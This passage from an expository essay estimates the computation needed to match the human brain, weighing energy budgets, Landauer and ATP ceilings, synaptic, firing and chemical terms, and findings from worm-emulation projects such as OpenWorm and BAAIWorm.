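of the time. Many synapses fail far more often than that, so a neuron's response has to survive lost spikes. This makes it unlikely that a neuron computes something as delicate as factoring directly from its raw input. It could still do a long calculation on averages, or on values it has already stored.

The narrow output is a firmer limit on how quickly a cell could report its memories. At 10 bits per second, a neuron that used every CpG site to store information would need

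56 million bits ÷ 10 bits per second ≈ 65 days

to transmit it all. Even the more cautious figure of 10 kilobytes would take more than two hours. A cell could use a large store without ever sending out all of it, just as a computer rarely prints its whole memory. But if spikes are to make stored facts available to other neurons, as Gallistel proposes, each neuron can send only a small part of a large store in the time it takes to act.

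### Levy and Calvert's energy audit

William Levy and Victoria Calvert's *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021) estimates that the human cortex uses 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation.

The ratio depends on what Levy and Calvert count as computation. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, explains that they separate moving information, as the optic nerve does, from transforming it. They treat each neuron as estimating some hidden quantity from its synaptic input and expressing the estimate as the time between one spike and the next. They count the energy used to gather the input and form the estimate as computation, and the energy used for spikes as communication.

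They then ask how much input a neuron should gather before it fires, assuming evolution has favoured the most information per joule. If the neuron gathers too little, it uses a lot of energy on a spike that carries a poor estimate. Beyond a certain point, each further input uses energy but barely improves the estimate. Two calculations of the number of synaptic transmissions needed to fire a neuron gave 2,500 and 2,000. The close agreement is some evidence that their definition reflects a real pressure on neurons.

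The estimated ratio of communication to computation costs has changed considerably between versions of the work. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. They also derived an information rate of more than 7 bits per second per neuron, close to Christiano's 10. An earlier analysis of costs within a neuron, by Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), assigned 99.998% to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to 1. It predicted that one aspect of neural computation runs near the physical limit of efficiency, whereas the later analyses estimated that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times the minimum energy physically required. These differences probably come more from how the researchers separated communication from computation than from new measurements of the brain.

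The audit also does not settle whether computing happens in synapses, dendrites or molecules, because it starts from a definition of computation close to the processor view. That definition excludes a chain of kinases that recorded the order of inputs, even if the animal relied on it.

A process that uses a small share of the energy can still perform a large share of the operations. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives an example from computer chips, where adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A chip can therefore do a lot of arithmetic while using most of its energy to move data. If anything, the energy needed for communication is a reason to do more processing before sending a message. The paper makes this argument for dendrites, and the argument would apply equally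 to molecules.

### Where the rest of the energy goes

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) calculated how rodent grey matter uses its signalling energy: 47% goes to spikes, 34% to the effects of the neurotransmitter glutamate on receiving cells, 13% to maintaining resting voltages and 3% to recycling glutamate.

In Lennie's 2003 budget for the human cortex's total energy use, spikes take 13%, maintaining resting voltages takes 28% in neurons and 10% in glia, and everything else takes about half. *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) revised the rodent figures after experiments showed that mammalian spikes use much less energy than researchers had assumed. Carlsmith reports its budget for the cortex as 44% for synaptic processes, 16% for spikes, 15% for resting voltages and 25% for housekeeping.

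Housekeeping includes making proteins and lipids, which a cell would also do to store memories in its molecules. The researchers got the 25% figure by assuming, rather than measuring, that housekeeping uses a third as much energy as signalling. Other budgets put housekeeping at 25% to 50%, or 5 to 10 of the brain's 20 watts, and a 2015 review found the evidence inconclusive for many of the processes involved. Most of this energy probably goes to upkeep, but nobody has shown that all of it does.

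Carlsmith considers using energy budgets to estimate the computation needed for learning. If ordinary signalling uses more than half the energy, learning uses less than half, so the total computation should be less than twice that needed for signalling. He calls this argument very naive. It works only if computation rises with energy use, which may not be true in a neuron, because one spike uses as much energy as billions of phosphate transfers.

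Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which found that a brain doing an active task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. The extra 5% is about 1 watt, but it does not measure the computation a task needs, since the task also relies on activity that continues at rest. Jamadar (2025) also notes that energy use at rest differs substantially between parts of the brain.

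### Ceilings from heat and ATP

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. Erasing a bit means putting a device into the same state whichever of two states it was in before. The device then has fewer possible states, so by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer gave the minimum as

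E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A brain that spent all its 20 watts on erasing bits, with perfect efficiency, could therefore erase

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives 1.6 × 10²² instead, because it puts the minimum at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. That value comes from using the base-10 logarithm of 2 rather than the natural logarithm, so 7 × 10²¹ is the better figure.

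An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling is about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Current digital multiplier designs erase about 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which would lower the ceiling to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The supply of ATP gives a ceiling closer to the biology. Lennie estimated that the human cortex uses 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute and accounts for 44% of the brain's energy. The whole brain then uses

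3.4 × 10²¹ ÷ 60 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ ATP per second.

If 10²⁰ ATP per second is divided among roughly 10¹¹ neurons, each neuron uses 10⁹ per second. This is an overestimate, because glia use some of the ATP. Measurements of glucose use support the figure. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) found that the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per second for each synapse. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses would therefore use about 2 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ ATP per second.

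Christiano would bet that a neuron needs at least 10 ATP to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. That would lower the upper limit to 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron.

| Quantity | Per neuron, per second |
|---|---|
| Bits sent to other cells | about 10 |
| Bits received from other cells | 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Chemical steps, on Bhalla's estimate | 10⁶ |
| Equivalents of a FLOP, at 10 ATP each | 10⁸ |
| ATP molecules used | 10⁹ |
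| Bits erased at the Landauer limit | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

If each of Bhalla's steps used one ATP molecule, together they would use only about 0.1% of a neuron's ATP. At that rate, the neuron would have enough energy for a hundred times as many steps, so energy is no obstacle to the small-computer view.

The seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to a layer 5 cell uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Cortical neurons consume about three times as much ATP as the average neuron, because the cerebellum's many small cells use very little. Even so, the network performs about seven FLOPs for every ATP molecule a typical cortical neuron consumes. By Christiano's figure, that is about 70 times more computation than the cell could do. This is further reason to think that the network computes the cell's output in a roundabout way. The smallest successful Branch-ELM uses 10⁷ FLOP/s, which is well within the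 cell's energy limit.

How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit is in dispute. *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, in Neuroscience News, describes a 2026 model in which Ma and Guo put the brain's energy use at only 1.26 times the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the energy that spikes use. One ATP releases about 25 kT, so a spike that uses 2.4 billion ATP releases about 6 × 10¹⁰ kT. If the spike carries 10 bits, it uses nearly 10 billion times the Landauer minimum per bit. Ma and Guo derived their figure from simulated patterns of electrical activity, so it should carry little weight against estimates of the energy real spikes use.

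### Computing without erasing bits

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing bits, and in principle a computer need not erase any. Adding 58 and 23 to get 81 erases information, because many other pairs also add up to 81. If the computer keeps the 58 alongside the 81, it can recover the 23 by subtraction. Any computation can be done in reversible steps like this, with a modest increase in time and memory. Even factoring the product of two primes need not erase anything, since the product and its factors determine each other. Larson told Open Philanthropy that, for this reason, he is not persuaded that Landauer's limit caps the computation needed to match the brain.

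A similar objection applies to counting ATP, because the count would miss every event that uses none. Heat makes the molecules in a cell constantly collide, bind, change shape and separate, and most of these events use no ATP. For example, two transcription factors can attach to a gene's control region without using ATP, and so form the soft AND described earlier.

Without a supply of energy, molecules in equilibrium separate as often as they bind, so they cannot carry out a sequence of steps in a reliable direction. A cell can drive them one way by changing a concentration, which takes energy. When calcium enters a neuron and binds to a protein, the binding uses no ATP, but the cell later uses about one ATP per ion to pump the calcium out. The neuron's ATP use therefore includes the energy for resetting the system, though many binding events that use no ATP might occur before each reset.

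Christiano accepts much of the objection. He told Open Philanthropy that Landauer's principle alone gives no upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. He also doubts that erasing bits is the natural way to compute. For instance, if proteins could directly multiply a list of numbers by a large adjustable matrix, Landauer's principle would require only that the multiplication be reversible, and reversible multiplications are just as useful for deep learning. A brain with access to such proteins might have evolved to rely on them from the start.

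Christiano replies that reversible machinery would be extraordinarily hard to build. An ordinary computer uses energy to force its parts into a known state before each step. A reversible computer can't do this, so it has to work correctly whatever state each relevant part is in. Christiano thinks that a brain doing this would be qualitatively more impressive than any other biological machinery we know of. He would be extremely surprised if the brain got more useful computation from one ATP than engineers get from one FLOP, and he is very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough to match what the brain does.

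Other experts whom Carlsmith consulted gave physical reasons to agree. The brain is warm, its parts are large by molecular standards, and it relies on diffusion, which is irreversible. It also has to boost its signals above the noise, which wastes energy. In a comment on the forum post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Jake Cannell argues that fast, reliable computing needs much more energy than the Landauer minimum, and that a reversible computer has to be much larger or slower. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thinks that some nearly reversible processes could contribute to the brain's computing, but he sees no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to build.

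Most of this evidence concerns spikes and synapses, which use a lot of energy partly because they have to carry signals across a distance. Molecular machinery can be far more efficient. According to a 2017 analysis that Carlsmith cites, the machinery that builds proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer minimum for each amino acid it adds. The inefficiency of spikes is therefore weak evidence about the chemistry inside the cell. But building proteins is still irreversible work that uses ATP or similar fuel at every step. To exceed the ceilings, a cell would need molecules that perform long, reliable computations almost without fuel, and nobody has found such molecules.

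## Estimating the brain's operations per second under each account

Energy limits how much computing a neuron's molecules could do, but not how much they actually do. One can estimate the brain's operations per second as a sum of three terms, for synapses, firing and chemistry:

F = S·a + N·r·d + N·c·g

- F is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough to match the brain's performance.
- S is the number of spikes through synapses per second.
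- a is the number of FLOPs a model needs for each of those spikes, including any learning.
- N is the number of neurons, about 10¹¹.
- r is the number of times per second the model decides whether a neuron fires.
- d is the number of FLOPs per firing decision.
- c is the number of chemical operations per neuron per second that the other terms leave out.
- g is the number of FLOPs a model needs for each chemical operation.

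The chemical term is close to zero on the processor view but could be the largest of the three terms on the small-computer view. Carlsmith's estimate has no separate term for chemistry inside the cell, though his figure for operations per spike allows for the chemistry of learning.

### The synaptic term

The lowest plausible value for a is 1, because adding a synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage takes one operation. The addition does not need much precision. Most estimates of the information in a synaptic weight run from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. With a at 1 and 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, the synaptic term is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

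Carlsmith's high value for a is 100, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷. One reason to go above 1 is that a real synapse does not change the voltage in a single jump. Its channels open and close over perhaps 20 milliseconds, and the shape of the response affects how it combines with others. In 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed about 40 FLOPs for this and 10 for learning. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and five spikes per second, which gives

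2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 5 × 50 = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

At the lower firing rates that energy budgets imply, the same method gives about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶.

Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, expects that a model could simplify or omit the shape of the response, but he thinks one FLOP per spike may be too few. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he suggests that a synapse could have dozens of internal states, so that its effect depends on recent spikes, ion concentrations and which neuromodulators are present. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike. He says thousands would be very strange, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms, all of them noisy.

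Most published models of learning add fairly little computation. Hebb's rule takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how a change in each weight would affect the error, and roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Benna and Fusi's model gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not wipe out old memories. By Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate, this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30. Nobody knows whether the brain uses any of these methods. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*, the computer scientist found it reasonable to allow 100 FLOPs per spike and double that for learning, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

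All these estimates count operations only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 1,000 steps per second, even one FLOP per update comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is 1,000 to 10,000 times the total at one FLOP per spike, so this choice changes the estimate more than the choice between 1 and 100 FLOPs per spike. As with dendrites, the extra updates are necessary only if the synapse changes between spikes in ways that a model cannot summarise.

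### The firing term

The cost of firing decisions depends on the neuron model. Multiplying the cost per cell by 10¹¹ neurons gives these totals:

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Simple threshold, applied every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two-variable model | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model with one compartment | 10¹⁷ |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 10¹⁸ |
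| Seven-layer convolutional network | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith uses a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second because he thinks a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than enough. When he wrote, the seven-layer network was the main evidence for a much higher figure. The Branch-ELM has since matched the same simulated cell with about 2,000 times less computation. The Branch-ELM's total of 10¹⁸ is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, though it includes processing synaptic input.

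Pearlmutter expects the computation needed for firing decisions to be "in the noise", since the brain has far more synapses than neurons. That holds only if a model computes these decisions rarely. A neuron receives about 100 to 10,000 spikes per second. Processing them takes 100 to 10,000 FLOP/s at one FLOP per spike, while Izhikevich's model needs 13,000 FLOP/s regardless of how many spikes arrive.

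Sarpeshkar counted the computation for a decision only when a neuron fires. At 1,200 FLOPs per decision and one spike per second, modeling the whole brain with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁷. Christiano similarly suggested that a program could collect a neuron's input over many time steps and then calculate all its output spikes at once.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and other estimates

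The synaptic and firing terms add up to roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and he sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He trained in philosophy, and he warns that the more than 30 experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives a figure at the bottom of the range in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019*. He counts only the cortex:

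10¹⁰ neurons × 10³ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Zador thinks that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Much of his doctoral research examined the idea that dendrites are the key difference between real brains and artificial networks. He concluded that a handful of artificial neurons could do the work of one real neuron.

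In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a middling estimate of 10¹⁵ multiplications per second for the brain, based on 10¹¹ neurons, 10³ synapses per neuron and 10 spikes per second. If a neuron is more like a three-layer network that trains itself internally, he would multiply this by 10⁵, giving a high estimate of 10²⁰.

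Kording's hunch is that a model has to divide each neuron into pieces about 10 micrometres long, which means hundreds or perhaps thousands of pieces. If a neuron has 1,000 pieces and each costs as much as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the total is again about 10²⁰:

1,000 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 10¹¹ ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

He also has an unusual argument for expecting neurons to be this complicated. If the brain can signal to a synapse how to change so that the neuron fires more usefully, the same signal could adjust individual ion channels without extra resources. A neuron has many more ion channels than synapses, and they alter how its synapses interact. The idea is hard to test because current techniques are very bad at measuring lasting changes in ion channels.

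Other published figures vary widely. *Complex chemical reaction networks for future information processing* mentions more than 200 trillion (2 × 10¹⁴) operations per second, which is within Carlsmith's range. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil reached 10¹⁹ calculations per second by allowing 1,000 calculations for each of about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second, to cover interactions in the dendrites.

One can also estimate the brain's computation without counting its mechanisms, by scaling up from a part whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as detecting edges and motion. It has a million output cells, and he allowed 100 calculations per detection and ten detections per second:

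10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Multiplying an estimate of the retina's computation based on edge detection by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Scaling up newer neural networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

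These networks learn from the cells' recorded responses, so they capture the effects of any chemistry that contributed to those responses. But the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so this method is a poor guide to the chemistry of memory. The networks may also do more arithmetic than the retina's task requires, as the seven-layer model of the cortical cell did.

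### The cost of modelling finer detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated how much computation a brain model would need at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from their table:

| Level of detail | What it adds | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | Activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
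| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | The forms that groups of proteins take | 10²⁷ |
| Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Random events in each molecule | 10⁴³ |

Simulating the brain at the level of small molecules instead of spikes multiplies the estimated operations per second by ten million. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants seemed to agree that the necessary level of detail lay between those two. The workshop probably attracted people who already took emulation seriously.

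The estimates are rough. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking networks doesn't match the method used for the rest of the table. With 10¹⁵ entities, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 time steps per second, that method gives 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second.

Simulating a system's parts can also take far more computation than the system itself performs. Carlsmith imagines someone applying the same method to a V100 graphics processor without knowing how it works. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly note that a program can emulate a computer by reproducing what its parts do to stored information, without simulating their electronics. Nobody yet knows how much of a neuron's chemistry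 a model could similarly leave out.

### Three scenarios for the chemical term

In the lowest scenario, chemistry only adjusts the neuron slowly. Fitch puts the number of control modules in the human genome, stretches of DNA where transcription factors raise or lower the activity of nearby genes, at roughly 100,000. He adds that this binding is fairly stable for hours or days. If a model recalculates every module once an hour at 10 FLOPs each, a neuron needs

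100,000 × 10 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 280 FLOP/s,

and the whole brain needs about 3 × 10¹³. That adds 3% to an estimate of 10¹⁵. Recalculating every ten minutes would add 17%.

The neurons that control rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach fit this scenario. Marblestone explains that gene expression in equivalent neurons varies a lot from crab to crab, but the levels are correlated within each crab. This suggests that many combinations can produce the same rhythm and that the cell's molecular machinery finds one of them. Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce the rhythm well without simulating that machinery. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, told Open Philanthropy that the circuit's biology also lets it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot reproduce.

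A middle scenario uses Bhalla's figure of a million chemical computations per neuron per second. At one FLOP each, they add 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. A realistic cost is somewhat higher. Suppose molecules A and B combine to form C, which can also split apart again. Over a short time Δt, the amount of C changes by

ΔC = (k₁·A·B − k₂·C)·Δt

where k₁ and k₂ are reaction rates. Calculating this takes five FLOPs, and updating the amounts of A, B and C takes three more. At 8 FLOPs per step, the chemical term is 8 × 10¹⁷. Some of this chemistry sets synaptic weights, so the allowance for learning in the synaptic term may already cover part of it.

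In the highest scenario, chemistry brings the brain's total to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Each neuron would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 1.25 billion chemical steps per second at 8 FLOPs each, which is more steps than the neuron has ATP molecules available. The table compares the scenarios with Christiano's energy-based limit of 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the brain.

| Scenario | Steps per neuron per second | FLOPs per step | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Share of the energy-based limit |
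|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adjustment | 28 | 10 | 3 × 10¹³ | 0.0003% |
| Bhalla's rate, simplest steps | 10⁶ | 1 | 10¹⁷ | 1% |
| Bhalla's rate, simulated reactions | 10⁶ | 8 | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 8% |
| Bhalla's rate, complex steps | 10⁶ | 100 | 10¹⁹ | 100% |
| Enough to reach 10²¹ | 1.25 × 10⁹ | 8 | 10²¹ | 10,000% |

A simulation could still require that much computation even if the neuron computes far less. If a program updates a million reactions in each neuron every millisecond, at 8 FLOPs per update, it needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Most of these updates would change very little, because a reaction that takes about a second to respond completes only about 0.1% of its response in a millisecond. Updating such reactions ten times per second would reduce the total to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

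In 2002, the philosopher Paul Thagard treated proteins as processors and estimated that the brain performs 10²¹ calculations per second. As Carlsmith quotes him, he multiplied a billion proteins per neuron by 100 billion neurons and got 10¹⁷, but the correct product is 10²⁰. The brain uses about 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, or about one per protein. At ten calculations per protein per second, each calculation could use only a tenth of an ATP molecule on average, even if none went to spikes.

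On this evidence, Bhalla's rate is a reasonable high scenario for chemistry that affects performance, and 10²¹ operations per second is very unlikely. If all million steps matter and a model cannot summarise them, the brain needs nearly a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. That is still about a thousand times below 10²¹, to which he gives less than a 10% chance.

### A large memory that needs few operations

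Storing a memory inside a cell takes space, while using it takes operations. Suppose a neuron could store information at every CpG site in its DNA, for a total of 7 megabytes. If it uses the entire store once every three hours, at one FLOP per byte, it needs

7,000,000 ÷ 10,800 ≈ 650 FLOP/s.

For the whole brain, this adds about 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 6.5% of 10¹⁵. The store would be about 700 to 7,000 times larger than the neuron's synaptic weights if each weight takes one byte, so an engineer would need far more memory but hardly any more processing power.

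Comparisons based on possible states can blur this distinction. If each of the 1,600 human transcription factors is either present or absent, recording a cell's combination takes 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, while Fitch estimates that a neuron's synaptic weights hold 1 to 10 kilobytes. He describes the 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations as vastly more than the number of synapses, but a cell is in only one of them at a time.

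A large store would add many operations if the neuron had to combine all of it with incoming signals at short intervals. The next table shows the computation this would require across the whole brain, again at one FLOP per byte, for the full 7 megabytes and for the more cautious estimate of 10 kilobytes.

| How often each neuron uses its whole store | FLOP/s with 10 kilobytes | FLOP/s with 7 megabytes |
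|---|---|---|
| Every three hours | 10¹¹ | 6.5 × 10¹³ |
| Every second | 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Every millisecond | 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Looking up one item takes much less computation. A neuron that retrieves a single stored duration before it fires needs only a few operations, however many other durations it has stored.

The bottom row is also hard to reconcile with how slowly cells read their genes. Marks on DNA affect fast responses only through proteins the cell has already made, so a model could represent many of their effects as occasionally updated settings for the cell's channels and receptors.

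Determining what to store might take more operations than reading it. Marblestone describes a rule by which a synapse strengthens only if the cells on both sides were active and dopamine arrived within about three seconds. Under this rule, the synapse needs a temporary record of recent activity, even if its strength rarely changes. Updating that record takes a few FLOPs per spike, which fits easily within Carlsmith's allowance. It would take many more if the record required simulating hundreds of reactions between one spike and the next.

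### Does slow chemistry need little computation?

Carlsmith takes a process's slowness as evidence that modelling it needs few FLOP/s, since it seems harder to do a lot of useful computing with slow parts. Zador agrees that slow processes add little, and says the same of signals that affect many cells at once, because such signals take fewer bits to specify. But the total depends on both how often each quantity changes and how many there are.

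The argument works well for the nucleus. A neuron with many synapses may receive 10,000 spikes per second. If its genes respond once an hour, a model would need 36 million separate quantities in the nucleus to match that rate, far more than Fitch's 100,000 control modules.

The argument is much weaker for synapses. A spike lasts about a millisecond, but at a synapse that receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second, spikes arrive an average of 1 to 10 seconds apart. Chemistry that takes seconds is therefore about as fast as the synapse's input. If each of 100 reactions at a synapse takes one step per second, the synapse goes through 100 to 1,000 chemical steps for every spike it receives. Bhalla's rate can therefore exceed the simplest estimates of the synaptic term, even though the chemistry is slow.

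Marblestone raises a similar objection about neuropeptides. They act slowly, and a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet. But the brain has more than a hundred kinds, and they might interact in complicated ways. Suppose a model tracks 100 kinds at every neuron and calculates the interaction of every pair ten times per second. At one FLOP per pair, it needs

4,950 pairs × 10 × 10¹¹ neurons ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

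Calculating every group of three would raise this to 1.6 × 10¹⁷. A large number of interactions can therefore make up for their slowness, but in this case only if nearly all the possible ones matter. Neuropeptides also spread through the space between cells, so neighbouring neurons could share much of the calculation.

Very fast chemistry can need little computation too. Kording explains that some molecules settle into balance so quickly that a model can replace them with their average state. For example, if calcium binds to a protein much faster than the calcium level changes, the model can calculate the bound fraction as

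Ca / (Ca + K)

where Ca is the calcium concentration and K is the concentration at which half the protein is bound. It doesn't have to follow each molecule. Kording says that this averaging fails across a whole neuron, and that researchers disagree about how small the pieces must be.

The reactions that need the most computation are therefore those that change about as fast as the neuron's signals and differ from place to place, but even these may be easy to summarise. For example, the retina adapts to light through a chain of chemical reactions, and Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Open Philanthropy that a model with three variables can capture the effect.

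### Why experts disagree

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eric Jonas, September 17, 2019*, Jonas, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, says that estimates of the brain's computation could be wrong by something like ten orders of magnitude. He mentions research on whether the brain stores some information in DNA, and says that molecular storage would change the estimates by "multiple orders of magnitude". He could well be right about memory, but molecular storage would change estimates of operations per second that much only if neurons also used much of the stored information every second or so.

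Jonas's other argument is more directly relevant to the number of operations. In the past 20 years, biologists have learned a great deal about non-coding RNA, the three-dimensional structure of the cell and the regulation of the proteins that package DNA. He says that the computation he can imagine a single cell doing now seems orders of magnitude more complex. This is a good reason to widen the range of estimates, but most of these discoveries concern how cells regulate themselves and do not show how much of that regulation affects thought. Jonas also allows that a piece of cortex might have several orders of magnitude more computing capacity than its task requires.

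De Schutter and Larson think researchers do not yet know enough to justify simplifying their models of the brain. De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that many common simplifications lack a solid scientific foundation and are just "the way we do things". He notes that evolution works by adding complexity, and would study the brain's mechanisms in detail before deciding what to leave out. Larson recommends using the most conservative estimates for now, because how much can be simplified is still unclear. Their caution makes sense as a research strategy, but it does not produce a best estimate. Adding more detail can raise the estimate as high as Sandberg and Bostrom's 10⁴³ FLOP/s for single molecules, and the brain has far too little energy to do that much useful computing.

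Marblestone and Zador expect better knowledge of the cell to change the estimates much less. Marblestone thinks it fairly well established that neurons are modular units without an extreme amount of internal computation. He argues that the first nervous systems did simple things and that evolution has reused their parts ever since, which would be difficult if every molecule mattered. Zador doubts that the brain has major undiscovered components, and thinks neuroscientists are missing the principles by which the known parts work together. However, Marblestone sees a substantial probability that his estimates rest on some basic mistake, and Zador says his views come mainly from gut feeling and scientific taste.

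Nobody has measured c, the number of chemical operations that matter, so none of these experts relies on a measurement of it. The Purkinje cell is probably the clearest known case of a neuron whose internal chemistry shapes what it does, and its timing would be easy to imitate. A model could store the learned interval and count down from it, using perhaps 2 FLOPs per millisecond. Even if every neuron in the brain ran such a timer constantly, the total would be 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One case cannot settle how much computation chemistry adds in general, but it shows that chemistry can be essential to a neuron's behaviour without adding much to the computation a model needs.

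Zador compares the study of the brain to using an existing car as a template for a new one. The builder will probably want to copy the engine and wheels, but can ignore the thread count on the bolts. Someone repairing the original car needs exactly the right bolt. Task-matching is like building the new car, while emulating a particular brain is closer to the repair.

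## What brain emulation projects show about the detail required

Simulations of real nervous systems can test how much detail a model needs. Researchers combine an animal's connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses, with a simple model of each neuron. They then check whether the simulation behaves like the animal. If it does, whatever they left out was unnecessary for that behaviour. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might lack some necessary chemistry inside the cell or just have the wrong strength for a synapse.

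*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. No model of any animal has yet passed a test like this.

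### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. They pieced it together from several worms, and later work found that up to 40% or 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

Stephen Larson's project, OpenWorm, has been trying to simulate the whole C. elegans worm since 2011. He told Open Philanthropy in 2019 and 2020 that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour. A very simple network could make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but researchers had to retrain it to make the worm crawl backwards. Even then, they did not know whether the simulated worm would reverse as often as a real one, or for the same reasons.

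BAAIWorm, from 2024, is the most advanced worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, divides each into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the worm senses. The model reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards food, but no other behaviour.

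Much of BAAIWorm is assumed rather than measured. Its builders checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against recordings and grouped the others with similar cells. If each of the 136 neurons can have its own density of each of the 14 channel types, the model has 1,904 unknown numbers before counting any synapse. Complete measurements of five cells would supply only 70 of them. The builders also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the model is right.

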